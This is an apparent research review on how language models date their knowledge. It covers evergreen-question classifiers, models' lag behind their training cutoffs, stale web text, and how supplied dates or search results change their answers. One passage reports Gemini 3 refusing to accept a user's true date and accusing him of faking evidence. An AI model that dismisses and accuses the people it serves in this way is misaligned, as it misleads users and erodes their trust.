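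A weakness of the method is that it compares a fact's whole duration with the time since training, ignoring how long the fact had already been true. If a president was in the last year of a four-year term in 2018, the method would treat that president's name as a safe answer for three more years. Zhang and Choi acknowledge this and leave regular cycles to future work.

### Sorting questions into evergreen and changing

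Pletenev and colleagues' method needs only the question, not a proposed answer. They call a question evergreen if its answer stays the same and mutable if it changes. Their dataset, EverGreenQA, contains 4,757 questions, most of them from users of a chat assistant. Trained linguists provided the labels and answers. Because so many of the users' questions were mutable, the team added 1,449 synthetic questions, mainly to supply more evergreen examples. GPT-4.1 translated the Russian originals into English and then into French, German, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese.

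The linguists generally treated a fact as settled if it had not changed for 20 to 30 years. By that rule, "What is the capital of Nigeria?" is evergreen, although the government moved from Lagos to Abuja in 1991. SituatedQA's definition would make the question context-dependent. The linguists' looser rule suits a system that answers questions about the present, but not one that has to answer questions about a past date.

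The team trained a small multilingual classifier, EG-E5, on 3,487 of the questions and tested it on the other 1,270. They also asked 12 general language models to classify the test questions after seeing ten labelled examples. The scores are F1 scores weighted by the size of each class and averaged over the seven languages:

| | F1 |
|---|---|
| **EG-E5** | 0.906 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 0.875 |
| **Qwen 2.5 32B** | 0.874 |
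| **GPT-4.1** | 0.807 |
| **Random guessing** | 0.637 |
| **Phi-3 medium (128k)** | 0.366 |

EG-E5 did about equally well in every language, scoring from 0.897 in Chinese to 0.913 in English. It had an advantage, though, because it had learned from thousands of labels by the same linguists, which reflected their 20-to-30-year rule. It scored 0.848 on FreshQA, a separate set of questions. The general models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

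Measuring a model's uncertainty turned out to be a poor substitute for asking it directly whether an answer depends on time or place. A model that has seen several answers to a question in its training text might spread its probability over them, and a program could detect that without asking the model anything. In a test with 400 questions, however, two standard measures of uncertainty correlated at only 0.17 to 0.35 with the linguists' labels. GPT-4o's decisions to search the web for the same questions correlated with the labels at 0.66 or higher. Either the model had learned to recognise changing facts, or OpenAI had given it a search policy that depends on them. A model that recognises the problem may still not tell the user. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) states in its subtitle that models "Rarely Ask Clarifying Questions".

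EG-E5's mistakes show that a question's wording can lack the information needed to classify it. The classifier wrongly labelled the Stephen King question and "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as evergreen. It also wrongly labelled "How long did the shortest war in history last?" as changing, along with questions about named recent years, such as who won best actor in 2024. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the errors about recent years to the classifier not having the current date. Labelling evergreen questions as changing was twice as common as the reverse, and it is usually less harmful because it leads to an unnecessary search rather than an outdated answer.

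### Is there an equivalent for place?

A search found no recent classifier built specifically for place. The nearest equivalent is still the one from SituatedQA in 2021, which Zhang and Choi tested on questions after a program had removed the location from them. It is unknown how well it would do on questions that people had asked without a location.

Classifiers that detect whether an answer changes over time can't detect whether it depends on place. The answer to "What is the emergency number?" has been 999 in Britain and 911 in the United States for decades, so the question is evergreen by the linguists' rule, and a system relying on that label would have no signal to be cautious. EverGreenQA includes the question "How can maternity capital be used for building a house?" Maternity capital is a Russian state benefit, so the question implicitly concerns Russia, but the dataset's labels record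 only whether the answer changes over time.

General detectors of unclear questions may catch some of these cases. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) treats a missing component as one type of underspecification, and a country could be such a component. Lee and colleagues' detector generates ten candidate answers and checks whether they contradict each other. It could flag the question about the emergency number if the answers included both 999 and 911, but it would only label the question "ambiguous", without identifying the country as the missing fact.

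A method designed to detect dependence on time might also work for place. Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions*, annotated 8,162 questions and detected the time-dependent ones by searching over disambiguated versions of each question. A system could similarly add "in France", "in Japan" or "in Brazil" to a question and compare the answers. This would directly apply the definition of a context-dependent question, but the system would need to know the facts for each country, and SituatedQA found models weakest in their knowledge of less-discussed countries.

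## Which year do models answer for when none is stated, and why is it often in the past?

Closed-book models often give answers that were already out of date when their training data ended. They can't include changes made after that date, but there is no obvious reason for their answers to be older than the data allow.

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has a training cutoff of September 2022. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports one answer from the model that was correct at that cutoff and one that was already out of date. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Tom Wolf, who held the office until January 2023. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, but the club had dismissed him in December 2020 and appointed two more coaches by the cutoff.

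The delay in an outdated answer therefore has two parts:

total delay = (date of asking − training cutoff) + (training cutoff − assumed year).

A model's lag is the gap between its training cutoff and the earlier year it answers for. If someone asks a question in 2026 and a model with a 2022 cutoff answers for 2019, the answer is seven years old. Four of those years have passed since the cutoff, and the other three are lag. Newer training data can reduce the time since the cutoff, but a model with a lag is also failing to use some of the data it already has.

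A model's uncertainty is a poor guide both to whether an answer can change and to whether it has changed. When Elbadry and colleagues tested six models with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024, standard measures of uncertainty scored between 0.49 and 0.57 at detecting changed answers, where 0.5 is chance.

### Estimating the assumed year from thousands of answers

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) measured the lag by comparing models' answers with the correct answers for each year from 2000 to 2023. The team built the questions from tables in the January 2024 English Wikipedia, such as lists of champions, that covered every year from 2010 to 2023. They showed GPT-4 a few rows of each table and asked it for undated questions about the latest state of affairs. A program then copied the answers for each year from the table. The team kept only questions with at least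 five different answers since 2000.

This produced 20,148 questions with an average of about 16 different answers each, so the answers change much more often than most countries' presidents do. The team checked 200 questions by hand and found that 185 were correct.

A single answer seldom shows which year a model has assumed. One of the test questions is "Which team won the UEFA Europa League?" "Sevilla" is right for 2014, 2015, 2016, 2020 and 2023, while "Villarreal" is right only for 2021. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked each model 9,000 test questions and scored its answers separately against the correct answers for each year. The year with the highest score is the best estimate of the year the model assumed.

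The score is F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. "Frankfurt" would score 67 out of 100 against "Eintracht Frankfurt", because its one word is right but half of the name is missing. Base models don't reliably answer a bare question, so each prompt began with five question-and-answer pairs about facts that don't change, such as the capital of France.

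Llama 2's answers fitted 2019 best, three years before its training cutoff. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models like this one "mostly" use earlier knowledge. An assumed year such as 2019 is best understood as the centre of a wide spread. Llama 2's answers scored 55.9 on average when each was compared with whichever year it fitted best, but only 19.8 against the answers for 2021 and 17.2 against those for 2022. The 55.9 is somewhat inflated, since a wrong answer has 24 chances to share a word with a right one, but the gap is large enough to show that the answers were spread over many years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) likewise found that no single year fitted the answers of OLMo 2 models to 18 questions about recurring events.

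### Is the newer answer missing or unused?

A low score for 2022 could mean that Llama 2 had learned the 2022 answers but gave older ones, or that it had never learned the 2022 answers. SituatedQA's scores on questions that depend on place were ambiguous in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues separated the two by steering the model towards 2022 without giving it the answers to the test questions. They did this in three ways:

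- They added "as of year 2022" to the prompt.
- They replaced the five timeless examples with questions whose answers change, and gave the 2022 answers.
- They fine-tuned the model on questions with 2022 answers, without mentioning the year.

For fine-tuning, they chose the 5,000 training questions whose answers the model was already best at producing when told the year. The training therefore mainly taught it which of its stored answers to give. The results for the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, were:

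| | F1 for 2022 | F1 for 2021 | F1 for the best-fitting year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| **Year stated** | 24.4 | 24.4 | 52.8 |
| **Examples with 2022 answers** | 27.6 | 22.8 | 53.6 |
| **Year and examples** | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| **Fine-tuned on 2022 answers** | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |
| **Fine-tuned on the newest answers it knew** | 25.7 | 23.5 | 57.9 |

Stating the year raised the 2022 score by 7.2 points without adding any facts about the questions, so Llama 2 must have stored many 2022 answers that it didn't give by default. Five examples with 2022 answers raised the score even more, although they didn't mention a year. The model could apparently infer the intended date from the answers alone.

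The study's abstract states that aligning the model to 2022 improves its performance "by up to 62%". This is a relative gain, not the share of questions answered correctly. Fine-tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on 2022 answers from 17.2 without any steering to 27.9, a gain of 10.7 points, or 62%. The best prompt, which had examples but no year, raised the score by 60% without any retraining. "Up to" isn't quite right, because the smallest version of Llama 2 improved by 69%, though only from 10.4 to 17.6.

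Several checks suggest that fine-tuning did more to change which answers the model gave than to teach it new facts. No training question came from the same Wikipedia page as a test question, and the model improved no more on test questions that resembled the training questions than on others. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years didn't move the model towards the present. Fine-tuning could also move the model towards the past, as training on answers from 2010 raised its score for that year to 2.8 times the original level.

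Missing knowledge was also part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the model for 2010, 2015, 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2023, then scored each on its own year. The 2019 copy scored highest. Even when a model answers for the right year, it may get fewer answers right for the last years of its training data than for slightly earlier ones. Llama 2's data included only part of 2022.

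Steering a model towards the newest year can make its answers worse when it doesn't know the newest one. Stating the year lowered Llama 2's score for the best-fitting year from 55.9 to 52.8, which suggests that some answers went from being right for an earlier year to being wrong for every year. To address this, Zhao and colleagues found the newest year whose answer the model could produce for each training question, then trained it to name that year before answering. This version, shown in the last row of the table, scored 2.2 points lower for 2022 than the one fine-tuned on 2022 answers, but its answers were more often right for some year.

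### Why older answers appear on more pages

A model might favour an old answer because more of its training data was written while that answer was correct. Suppose that A held an office for six years, B has held it for the two years since, and people publish 100 pages each year that name the current holder. The training data then contain 600 pages naming A and 200 naming B, all correct when written. A model that reproduced these proportions would answer "A" 75% of the time, and one that always gave the most common answer would always answer "A".

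B would catch up only after six years in office, so someone who served a shorter term would never become the most common answer while in office. Growth in the yearly number of pages helps B, but that number would have to rise by more than a third every year for B to be ahead after two years.

The count even makes B look better than it should, because people keep writing about a year's events after the year has ended. Match reports from 2019 appeared in 2019, but season reviews, player biographies and encyclopaedia articles about the same matches appeared for years afterwards. People have had no time to write such pages about the last months before a training cutoff. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this shortage of text explains why Llama 2 did worse on recent years, though they didn't examine its training data.

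Real models do more than count pages. Some pages have dates, and later ones may call A "the former president", so a model can learn that B came after A. The example therefore explains why models are biased towards older answers, but not how often they will give them.

Further training of a base model can also change the assumed year. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries, its answers shifted towards 2017. They think this is because the dataset's answers rely on information from about that time. Developers who train a chatbot on old questions and answers may unintentionally shift its answers to an earlier year too.

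Further training doesn't always make the problem worse. A version of ChatGPT with a September 2021 cutoff scored 23.8 for 2021, four points more than Llama 2. It scored ten points less than Llama 2 for the best-fitting year, so a larger share of its correct answers were for the final year of its data. Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, scored only 19.1 for 2021, so instruction tuning doesn't reliably help.

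### Dating a model with old versions of Wikipedia

If the page-count explanation is right, models should have absorbed old text more thoroughly than new text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues tested this in *Dated Data* (2024) using Wikipedia, which keeps every past version of its articles. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured which month's versions each model predicted best.

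Their measure was perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token given those before it. If a text has *n* tokens, and the model gives them the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better, often because its training data included the same or similar text.

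Suppose two versions of a ten-word sentence differ only in the president's name. The model gives each of the nine shared words a probability of 1/4, the old president's name 1/2 and the new president's name 1/8. The perplexity is about 3.7 for the old version and 4.3 for the new one, so the model fits the old version better. Cheng and colleagues used 512 tokens of each article. In a passage that long, the same change of name would alter the perplexity by only about 0.3%, so they needed many articles. For each month, they discarded the most extreme 5% of results and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

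An effective cutoff applies to one source, such as Wikipedia, so a model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia, news and tax law. It can also differ from the date of the newest copy of that source in the training data:

| | Newest web data | Wikipedia copy added deliberately | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo** | 2020 | March 2020 | March 2020 |
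| **RedPajama** | January 2023 | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| **FalconRW** | February 2023 | None | About January 2020 |

The first three models had the expected effective cutoff. They were all trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes the same March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. The effective cutoff of RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first LLaMA model, was almost four years earlier than the date of its Wikipedia copy.

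To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data for texts resembling the 5,000 articles and matched each text with the month of the most similar version. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023. That figure alone doesn't prove a long lag, since it includes versions from December 2022, only three months older than the newest copy. Stronger evidence is that the months with the most documents, around mid-2019, were also the months whose versions the model predicted best.

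The effective cutoff was the same for LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters, as one would expect if the cutoff depends on the training data.

### How new crawls bring in old pages

Much of the old text came from recent collections of web pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly copies a large part of the web, and developers combine several of its crawls. A crawl from 2023 contains whatever was online in 2023, including pages that nobody had changed since 2016. Some of those pages reproduce Wikipedia articles as they stood years earlier. FalconRW's developers removed Wikipedia's own site, but the model still learned old versions of Wikipedia articles from other sites.

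Combining crawls can count an old page many times. In the earlier example, suppose that someone crawls the web at the end of each of the eight years, that every page stays online, and that the developer keeps all the copies. A page from the first year then appears eight times, and a page from the last year appears once:

| | Pages naming A | Pages naming B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each page counted once** | 600 | 200 | 75% |
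| **All copies from eight crawls** | 3,300 | 300 | 92% |

Developers try to prevent this with deduplication, which removes repeated text. If it worked perfectly, the second row would match the first. Cheng and colleagues found that it often failed. C4, a widely used dataset made from an April 2019 crawl, still contained pairs of documents that differed only in spacing or only in the numbering of citations. RedPajama even contained exact duplicates.

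Versions of an article from different years are harder to handle, because they share most of their text but may differ on the facts that matter. If a program keeps both, the old version can still influence the model's answers. If it keeps only one, it has to identify the newer version, and a copied page may not include a date.

Removing duplicates can make a model's knowledge older. Cheng and colleagues compared Pythia with a version trained on a deduplicated Pile, which lacked the two extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. That version had an earlier effective cutoff and no longer showed a sharp fit to one month, because older copies from web crawls now made up a larger share of the training data. Developers can therefore reduce the lag by deliberately repeating current text, as the Pile's makers did.

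This evidence comes from measuring how well models predict text, not from asking them who held an office. A model could predict the 2019 version of an article best and still give the 2022 answer, because most of an article stays the same when one fact in it changes. RedPajama's effective cutoff and Llama 2's assumed year both fall in 2019, but they come from different models and different measurements, and Meta hasn't published Llama 2's training data. Old web text is a plausible cause of Llama 2's lag. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different proportions of old and new text and compare their answers.

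### Do newer models still lag?

The lag persists in at least some models whose training data extend into 2025, but its size depends heavily on the kind of fact. Nobody seems to have repeated Zhao and colleagues' year-by-year scoring on the leading models of 2026, so the evidence comes from narrower tests.

The clearest evidence comes from Vietnam, which merged its 63 provinces into 34 on 1 July 2025. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models and found that at least 20 knew about the reform. They asked these models which province old addresses belong to. When the question contained no date, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a date from after the reform raised this to as much as 100%, so at least some of these models had learned the new provinces but used the old ones by default.

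These conditions favour a large lag. The old provinces had appeared in Vietnamese text for decades, and the new ones could have appeared for little more than a year. The questions also contained old addresses, which might lead a model or a person to think of the old map, whereas a question such as "Who is the president?" has no such hint.

The lag seems to be much smaller for questions about who holds a position. Phan and Nguyen describe a 2026 study by Hossain and colleagues of changes of office between 2010 and 2024 in four base models. The models gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one in 4% to 10% of cases, even though the later name was still recoverable. That is far less than the page count alone would suggest. The models may have learned who came later from phrases such as "former president" in the text.

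The form of the question also affects which year models answer for. In evolveQA, a 2025 benchmark by Nakshatri and colleagues, models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write it themselves. This again suggests that the models had stored the newer answer but did not give it by default.

### Knowledge that thins out before the cutoff

Other tests measure what models know about dated events, without measuring the year they assume. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, wrote 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. A typical one asks who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find the dates at which a model's average score suddenly changed. If a model's knowledge were complete up to its stated cutoff, there would be a single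 drop at that date. Some results were:

| | Cutoff stated by the developer | Drops detected |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4** | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| **GPT-4o (August 2024 version)** | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 |
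| **gpt-oss-120b** | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024. Grok 4 and GPT-4o showed little or no early drop. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude's main training ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a smaller amount of newer text. But Claude also declined to answer more often after February 2023, in 47% of cases, up from 29%, so some of the drop may reflect caution.

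Twelve of the tested models, from nine companies, had their first drop in February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all changed their training data at the same point by chance, which is another reason to doubt that explanation. The questions may have become harder from that date, or the companies may have relied on the same web data, which covered later news less well. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 had no drop that month.

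A model can be wrong about its own cutoff. When asked, gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before the drop that Pęzik and colleagues detected and almost three years before OpenAI's stated date. A developer's date can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model whose knowledge extended past its stated cutoff, possibly by a few months.

Tests that use direct questions about current facts often give only the share of correct answers. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TDBench, which generates such questions from databases that record when each fact was true. On its questions about current Wikipedia facts, eight models from 2022 to 2024 averaged 57% correct, and GPT-4o did best with 74%. These figures don't show which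 year the models answered for, because they don't separate outdated answers from answers that were never right.

TDBench suggests one reason why a model might fail to choose the latest answer. When models also had to give the correct date the current answer began, their average score fell from 57% to 35%, and GPT-4o's fell from 74% to 49%. A model that has stored the names of several people who have held an office, but not when each took over, has little basis for deciding who is the most recent.

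In medicine, however, models answered questions about current clinical guidelines more accurately than questions about earlier versions. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that their accuracy on the earlier versions was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones. If only the amount of old text mattered, we would expect models to know guidelines that had been in force for years at least as well as their replacements. But the questions about earlier guidelines asked for the historical version, so the results don't show which version models would assume if a doctor didn't specify a date.

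## Does giving a model today's date or current documents correct the assumed year?

The previous section described models that had stored a newer answer but gave an older one. Telling a model today's date or giving it current documents can help, but a model that names the right year when asked may still answer other questions with facts from an earlier year.

### Two measures of a model's current year

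*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by a team at Stanford University, measures a model's current year in two ways. The first uses verb tense. People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2060 there will be", so the verb that a model predicts after "In [year] there" shows whether it treats that year as past. The associative year is the first year *y* for which

P(past verb after "In *y* there") < P(present or future verb after "In *y* there").

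The past verbs are "was" and "were", and the others are "is", "are" and "will".

Across 13 base models, the associative year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It matched the cutoff year for four models, was one year late for one, and was one or two years early for the other eight. The measure from *Dated Data*, the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, differed by an average of 2.71 years for the same models. The comparison is a little unfair to this older method, which covers only one source.

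The second measure, the declarative year, is the year a model names when asked. The team averaged the replies to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" For base models, the team instead used text to continue, such as "Today, the year is".

Base models don't consistently name one year as the current year. The team followed two sizes of OLMo 2, whose developer publishes the training data. After base training on text up to December 2023, the one-billion-parameter model named 2011 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the seven-billion-parameter model named 2016 on average. After the first round of instruction training, both consistently named 2023.

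The examples in that round mention 2023 more often than any other year. To test whether this affected the year the model named, the team retrained the smaller base model on altered examples. When they added 200 to the years, the model named 2223. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, it consistently named 2021. So instruction training made the model settle on one year even without years in the examples, but any years in the examples determined which one.

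### Why tense and facts point to different years

An associative year close to the training cutoff seems to conflict with the finding that models answer for a year well before it. But verb tense, the year a model names and the facts it gives are three separate measures, and they can disagree within a single model. The results for OLMo 2, with the one-billion version first where there are two values, were:

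| | Base models | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| **Associative year (verb tense)** | 2023, 2024 | Little change |
| **Declarative year (year named)** | 2011, 2016 | 2023, 2023 |
| **Effective cutoff for Wikipedia** | October 2018, September 2018 | Not measured |
| **Answers about the latest event or office-holder** | 4% current, 81% older | 25% current, 54% refusals |

The last row comes from the 18 questions about recurring events in the previous section, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. "Current" means correct at the training cutoff. The base models' use of tense suggested that the year was 2023 or 2024, but four out of five of their answers were out of date, though once correct.

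The page-count explanation from the previous section suggests why. Old and newer pages both influence which president a model names, but old pages have little effect on the verb it puts after "In 2022 there", because people writing in 2016, for example, seldom mentioned 2022 and used the future tense when they did. Text about a recent year mostly dates from that year or later, no matter how much older text is in the training data. The Stanford team didn't test this explanation, but they found that the associative year follows the training data. It moved two years later in both versions of OLMo 2 when base training switched to a second collection of text, and counts of years and verb tenses in the two collections also shifted later.

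### Attempts to change the year

The team then tried to change both years. The simplest method was to write "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, the text an operator places before a conversation. They tested the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 with every year from 1900 to 2250. A copy they had fine-tuned with such a sentence named the target year in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for a copy without that training. The associative year matched the target in only 1.7% of cases.

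The 1.7% rate makes a realistic update look harder than it is, because most of the 351 targets are decades from the present. The associative year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so only 12 targets could have matched, and a rate of 1.7% means that six did. Some of those matches may be luck, since the associative year did not rise steadily with the target. For example, it was 2029 for a target of 2029 but 2024 for a target of 2041.

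Other models had the same gap. Qwen3.5 27B named the target year every time, but its result for the associative year, the best recorded, was 53.3%. Larger models were not reliably better even at naming the year. Gemma 3 12B named it in 98.6% of cases and Gemma 3 27B in only 29.6%.

The team also tried changing the model itself, using eight target years from 1988 to 2223. Their methods included fine-tuning on examples with shifted years and weight editing, which directly alters selected parts of a model to change a particular association.

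| | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning on shifted years** | Within one year of all eight targets | Within three years of three targets |
| **Weight edit aimed at the declarative year** | Matched all eight targets | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| **Weight edit aimed at the associative year** | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight targets |

No method reliably changed both years, and the study didn't test whether changing either one affects the facts a model gives. A model that answers 2026 because its system prompt gives that year may still name the people who held office in 2021.

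### Does a date change factual answers?

For factual answers, it can matter more where the date appears than whether the model has it. Phan and Nguyen tested this on models that knew about Vietnam's 2025 reform of its provinces. They asked about 80 old addresses without naming the province and counted the answers that gave only the old province:

| Date supplied | Answers with only the old province |
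|---|---|
| **None** | 78–100% |
| **"Today is" in the system prompt** | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models |
| **"As of" in the question** | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for the other |
| **"As of" in the question, with reasoning** | 0% for seven of eight models, 31% for the other |

The models answered directly in the first three rows and reasoned in writing before answering in the last. For GPT-6 without reasoning, replacing "today is" in the system prompt with "as of" in the question reduced the share of outdated answers by 74 percentage points.

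Phan and Nguyen suggest that a model may interpret a date in the system prompt as the current date, but a date in the question as the period the answer should cover. Another of their results fits this explanation. When the question began with the Vietnamese for "currently", three Claude models named the new province first in 92% to 100% of answers, about as often as with a date. These models apparently had enough information to answer for the present but didn't take the undated question to be about the present.

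Giving models a tool that returns today's date helped very little. Of six models tested without reasoning, five never called it, and the sixth called it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province each time. When the date was in a tool result or an earlier message, 69% to 99% of answers still gave only the old province.

A date can also introduce errors. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 became 18 to 21 points less accurate on places whose province had not changed, because the date led them to name a neighbouring province. Phan and Nguyen also had a model rewrite each question using today's date. This reduced outdated answers for all six models they tried, but accuracy on unchanged places fell by 8 to 12 points.

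These comparisons come from single runs on one reform, and Phan and Nguyen designed them after seeing their main results. The differences between positions are still too large to be due to chance for most models, since each model answered the same questions in each condition.

### Facts that a date cannot supply

A date helps only if the model has stored the newer fact or can work it out. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 8,746 changes of office-holder. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the earlier and later holder, first for an undated question and then for one that began with "As of" and a date in the later holder's term.

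Even with the date, the smallest model gave the later holder a reasonable probability for only 28% of the changes, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 66%. The researchers treated the newer fact as missing for the rest. Without a date, every model gave the earlier holder a higher probability in 53% to 54% of cases, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two names.

The 4% to 10% figure in the previous section is much lower because it counts only facts that the models could recall, and only cases where adding the date made a model clearly prefer the later holder. It therefore understates how often these models prefer the earlier holder. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure represents about 600 changes out of roughly 4,700 cases where the model preferred the earlier holder. In the other 4,100 or so, the model either could barely recall the later name or didn't clearly prefer it even with the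 date. When a model had a recoverable newer answer, a one-line date prefix restored it 61% to 81% of the time.

Giving a model the date, however it is worded, can't help with a change that happened after the training cutoff and that nobody could have predicted. If the model from the first section's example, whose data end in December 2024, gets the date October 2026 in its system prompt, it still has no information about Pope Francis's death in April 2025 or Leo XIV's election in May. It could infer that Donald Trump is president, because its data include his election and the date of his inauguration, and it could calculate a living person's age. For the pope, the date can only show that the model's data are 22 months old, which is a reason to search or to warn the user.

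### Dates that users don't see

Many models receive a date without the user's knowledge. Software puts each conversation into a chat template, a fixed pattern of text and markers, before sending it to the model. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that the templates for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 include a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above the current date. Companies can also add the date on their own servers. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Dating the Model* that GPT-5.1 could still give the date when they left the system prompt empty.

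A hidden date can change a model's answers. The template for Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta, includes its knowledge cutoff and today's date. Phan and Nguyen found that with the standard template, the model gave only the new province for 55% of old addresses. That share fell to 9% when they removed both dates. When they replaced today's date with one from before the reform, 99% of the model's answers gave only the old province.

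This effect is much stronger than most models showed with a date in the system prompt. One possible reason is that Meta trained Muse-Glimmer with a date there, since similar training made OLMo 2 much better at naming the stated year. Muse-Glimmer also reasoned before every answer, which may have helped it apply the date.

The date can also affect answers that have nothing to do with time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine models the same questions with a year's worth of dates. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice tests and almost 8 points on school mathematics. Comparing the best and worst of hundreds of runs makes the effect look larger than it usually is. For Llama 3.1 8B on one multiple-choice test, the standard deviation across dates was only 0.78% of its average accuracy, the same as across different wordings of the system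 prompt. No date was consistently better than the others, so the effect makes models harder to compare but is little reason to leave out the date.

Dates far from the cutoff can lower accuracy more. *The Date You Didn't Set* describes a search for dates that reduce accuracy, which found examples such as 1941 and 3846 for the Llama models. Given these dates, the models often refused to answer and questioned the date. Operators are unlikely to use such dates, but a similar problem occurred with a real one.

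### The Gemini 3 episode

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. He told the model that it was 2025, but its replies kept giving the year as 2024. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his post, in which he wrote that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". When he offered evidence, it responded that he had faked images and search results, according to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*. The model's base training data reportedly extended only through 2024, and its search tool was off. It accepted the date once he turned the tool on.

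This is one person's account of one conversation, so it can't show how often such disputes happen, but it does show that a model may doubt a date given in a user's message. That doubt is not unreasonable, since users sometimes try to mislead models. The model had neither search nor a date from the operator, so it couldn't check the claim independently. The Stanford results suggest that it had the year wrong because a model learns which year to name from its training examples, which can't include the year in which someone will use it.

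### Moving a model's answers into the past

A date can also ask a model to answer for an earlier year. Researchers who test whether models can forecast events need this, because a model that already knows the outcome isn't forecasting. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to act as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. They used three kinds of question:

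| | Example | Expected answer | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | Who is the US president? (2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| **Word meanings** | What is "TikTok"? (about 2010) | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| **Consequences of later events** | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place? (2018) | 2020 | 19.2% |

The averages are for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Each fact question offered only two answers, one for the real cutoff and one for the simulated cutoff, and a change of answer counted as a success. Choosing between two answers is easier than recalling the right name, so models would probably score below 82.5% on open questions.

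The Olympics question was harder because it didn't mention the pandemic, which postponed the Games to 2021. A model had to set aside its knowledge of both the pandemic and its consequences. Two reasoning models did much better on such questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts based on recalling relevant knowledge also helped, most of all on these questions.

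### Search and current documents

Current documents can supply facts that a date alone can't. *FreshLLMs* (2023) presented an early method, FreshPrompt, which inserts Google search results into a model's prompt. In the paper's tests, FreshPrompt outperformed competing search-based methods on FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that includes fast-changing facts and false assumptions. The number and order of the search results affected its accuracy. The developers also promised to update FreshQA's reference answers regularly, unlike SituatedQA's answers, which are fixed and date from 2021.

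A current document is most useful when no outdated one appears beside it. Phan and Nguyen gave passages about the reform to seven small models that didn't know about it. With only the relevant new passage, these models answered 71% to 98% of questions correctly. The researchers then added passages that had been correct before the reform and counted the outdated answers:

| Passages supplied | Seven small models that didn't know of the reform | Five models that did |
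|---|---|---|
| **New only** | 2–19% | 0–0.8% |
| **Old and new, from the same type of source** | 14–30% | 0–5% |
| **New from Wikipedia, old from a template** | 32–62% | 1–16% |

The template passages were short texts generated from official tables. The small models did worst when the old information came from a template passage and the new information came from Wikipedia, perhaps because the template text was plainer and easier to use. These models rarely used dates to choose between passages. Adding a date to each passage reduced their outdated answers by at most four points in the same-source test.

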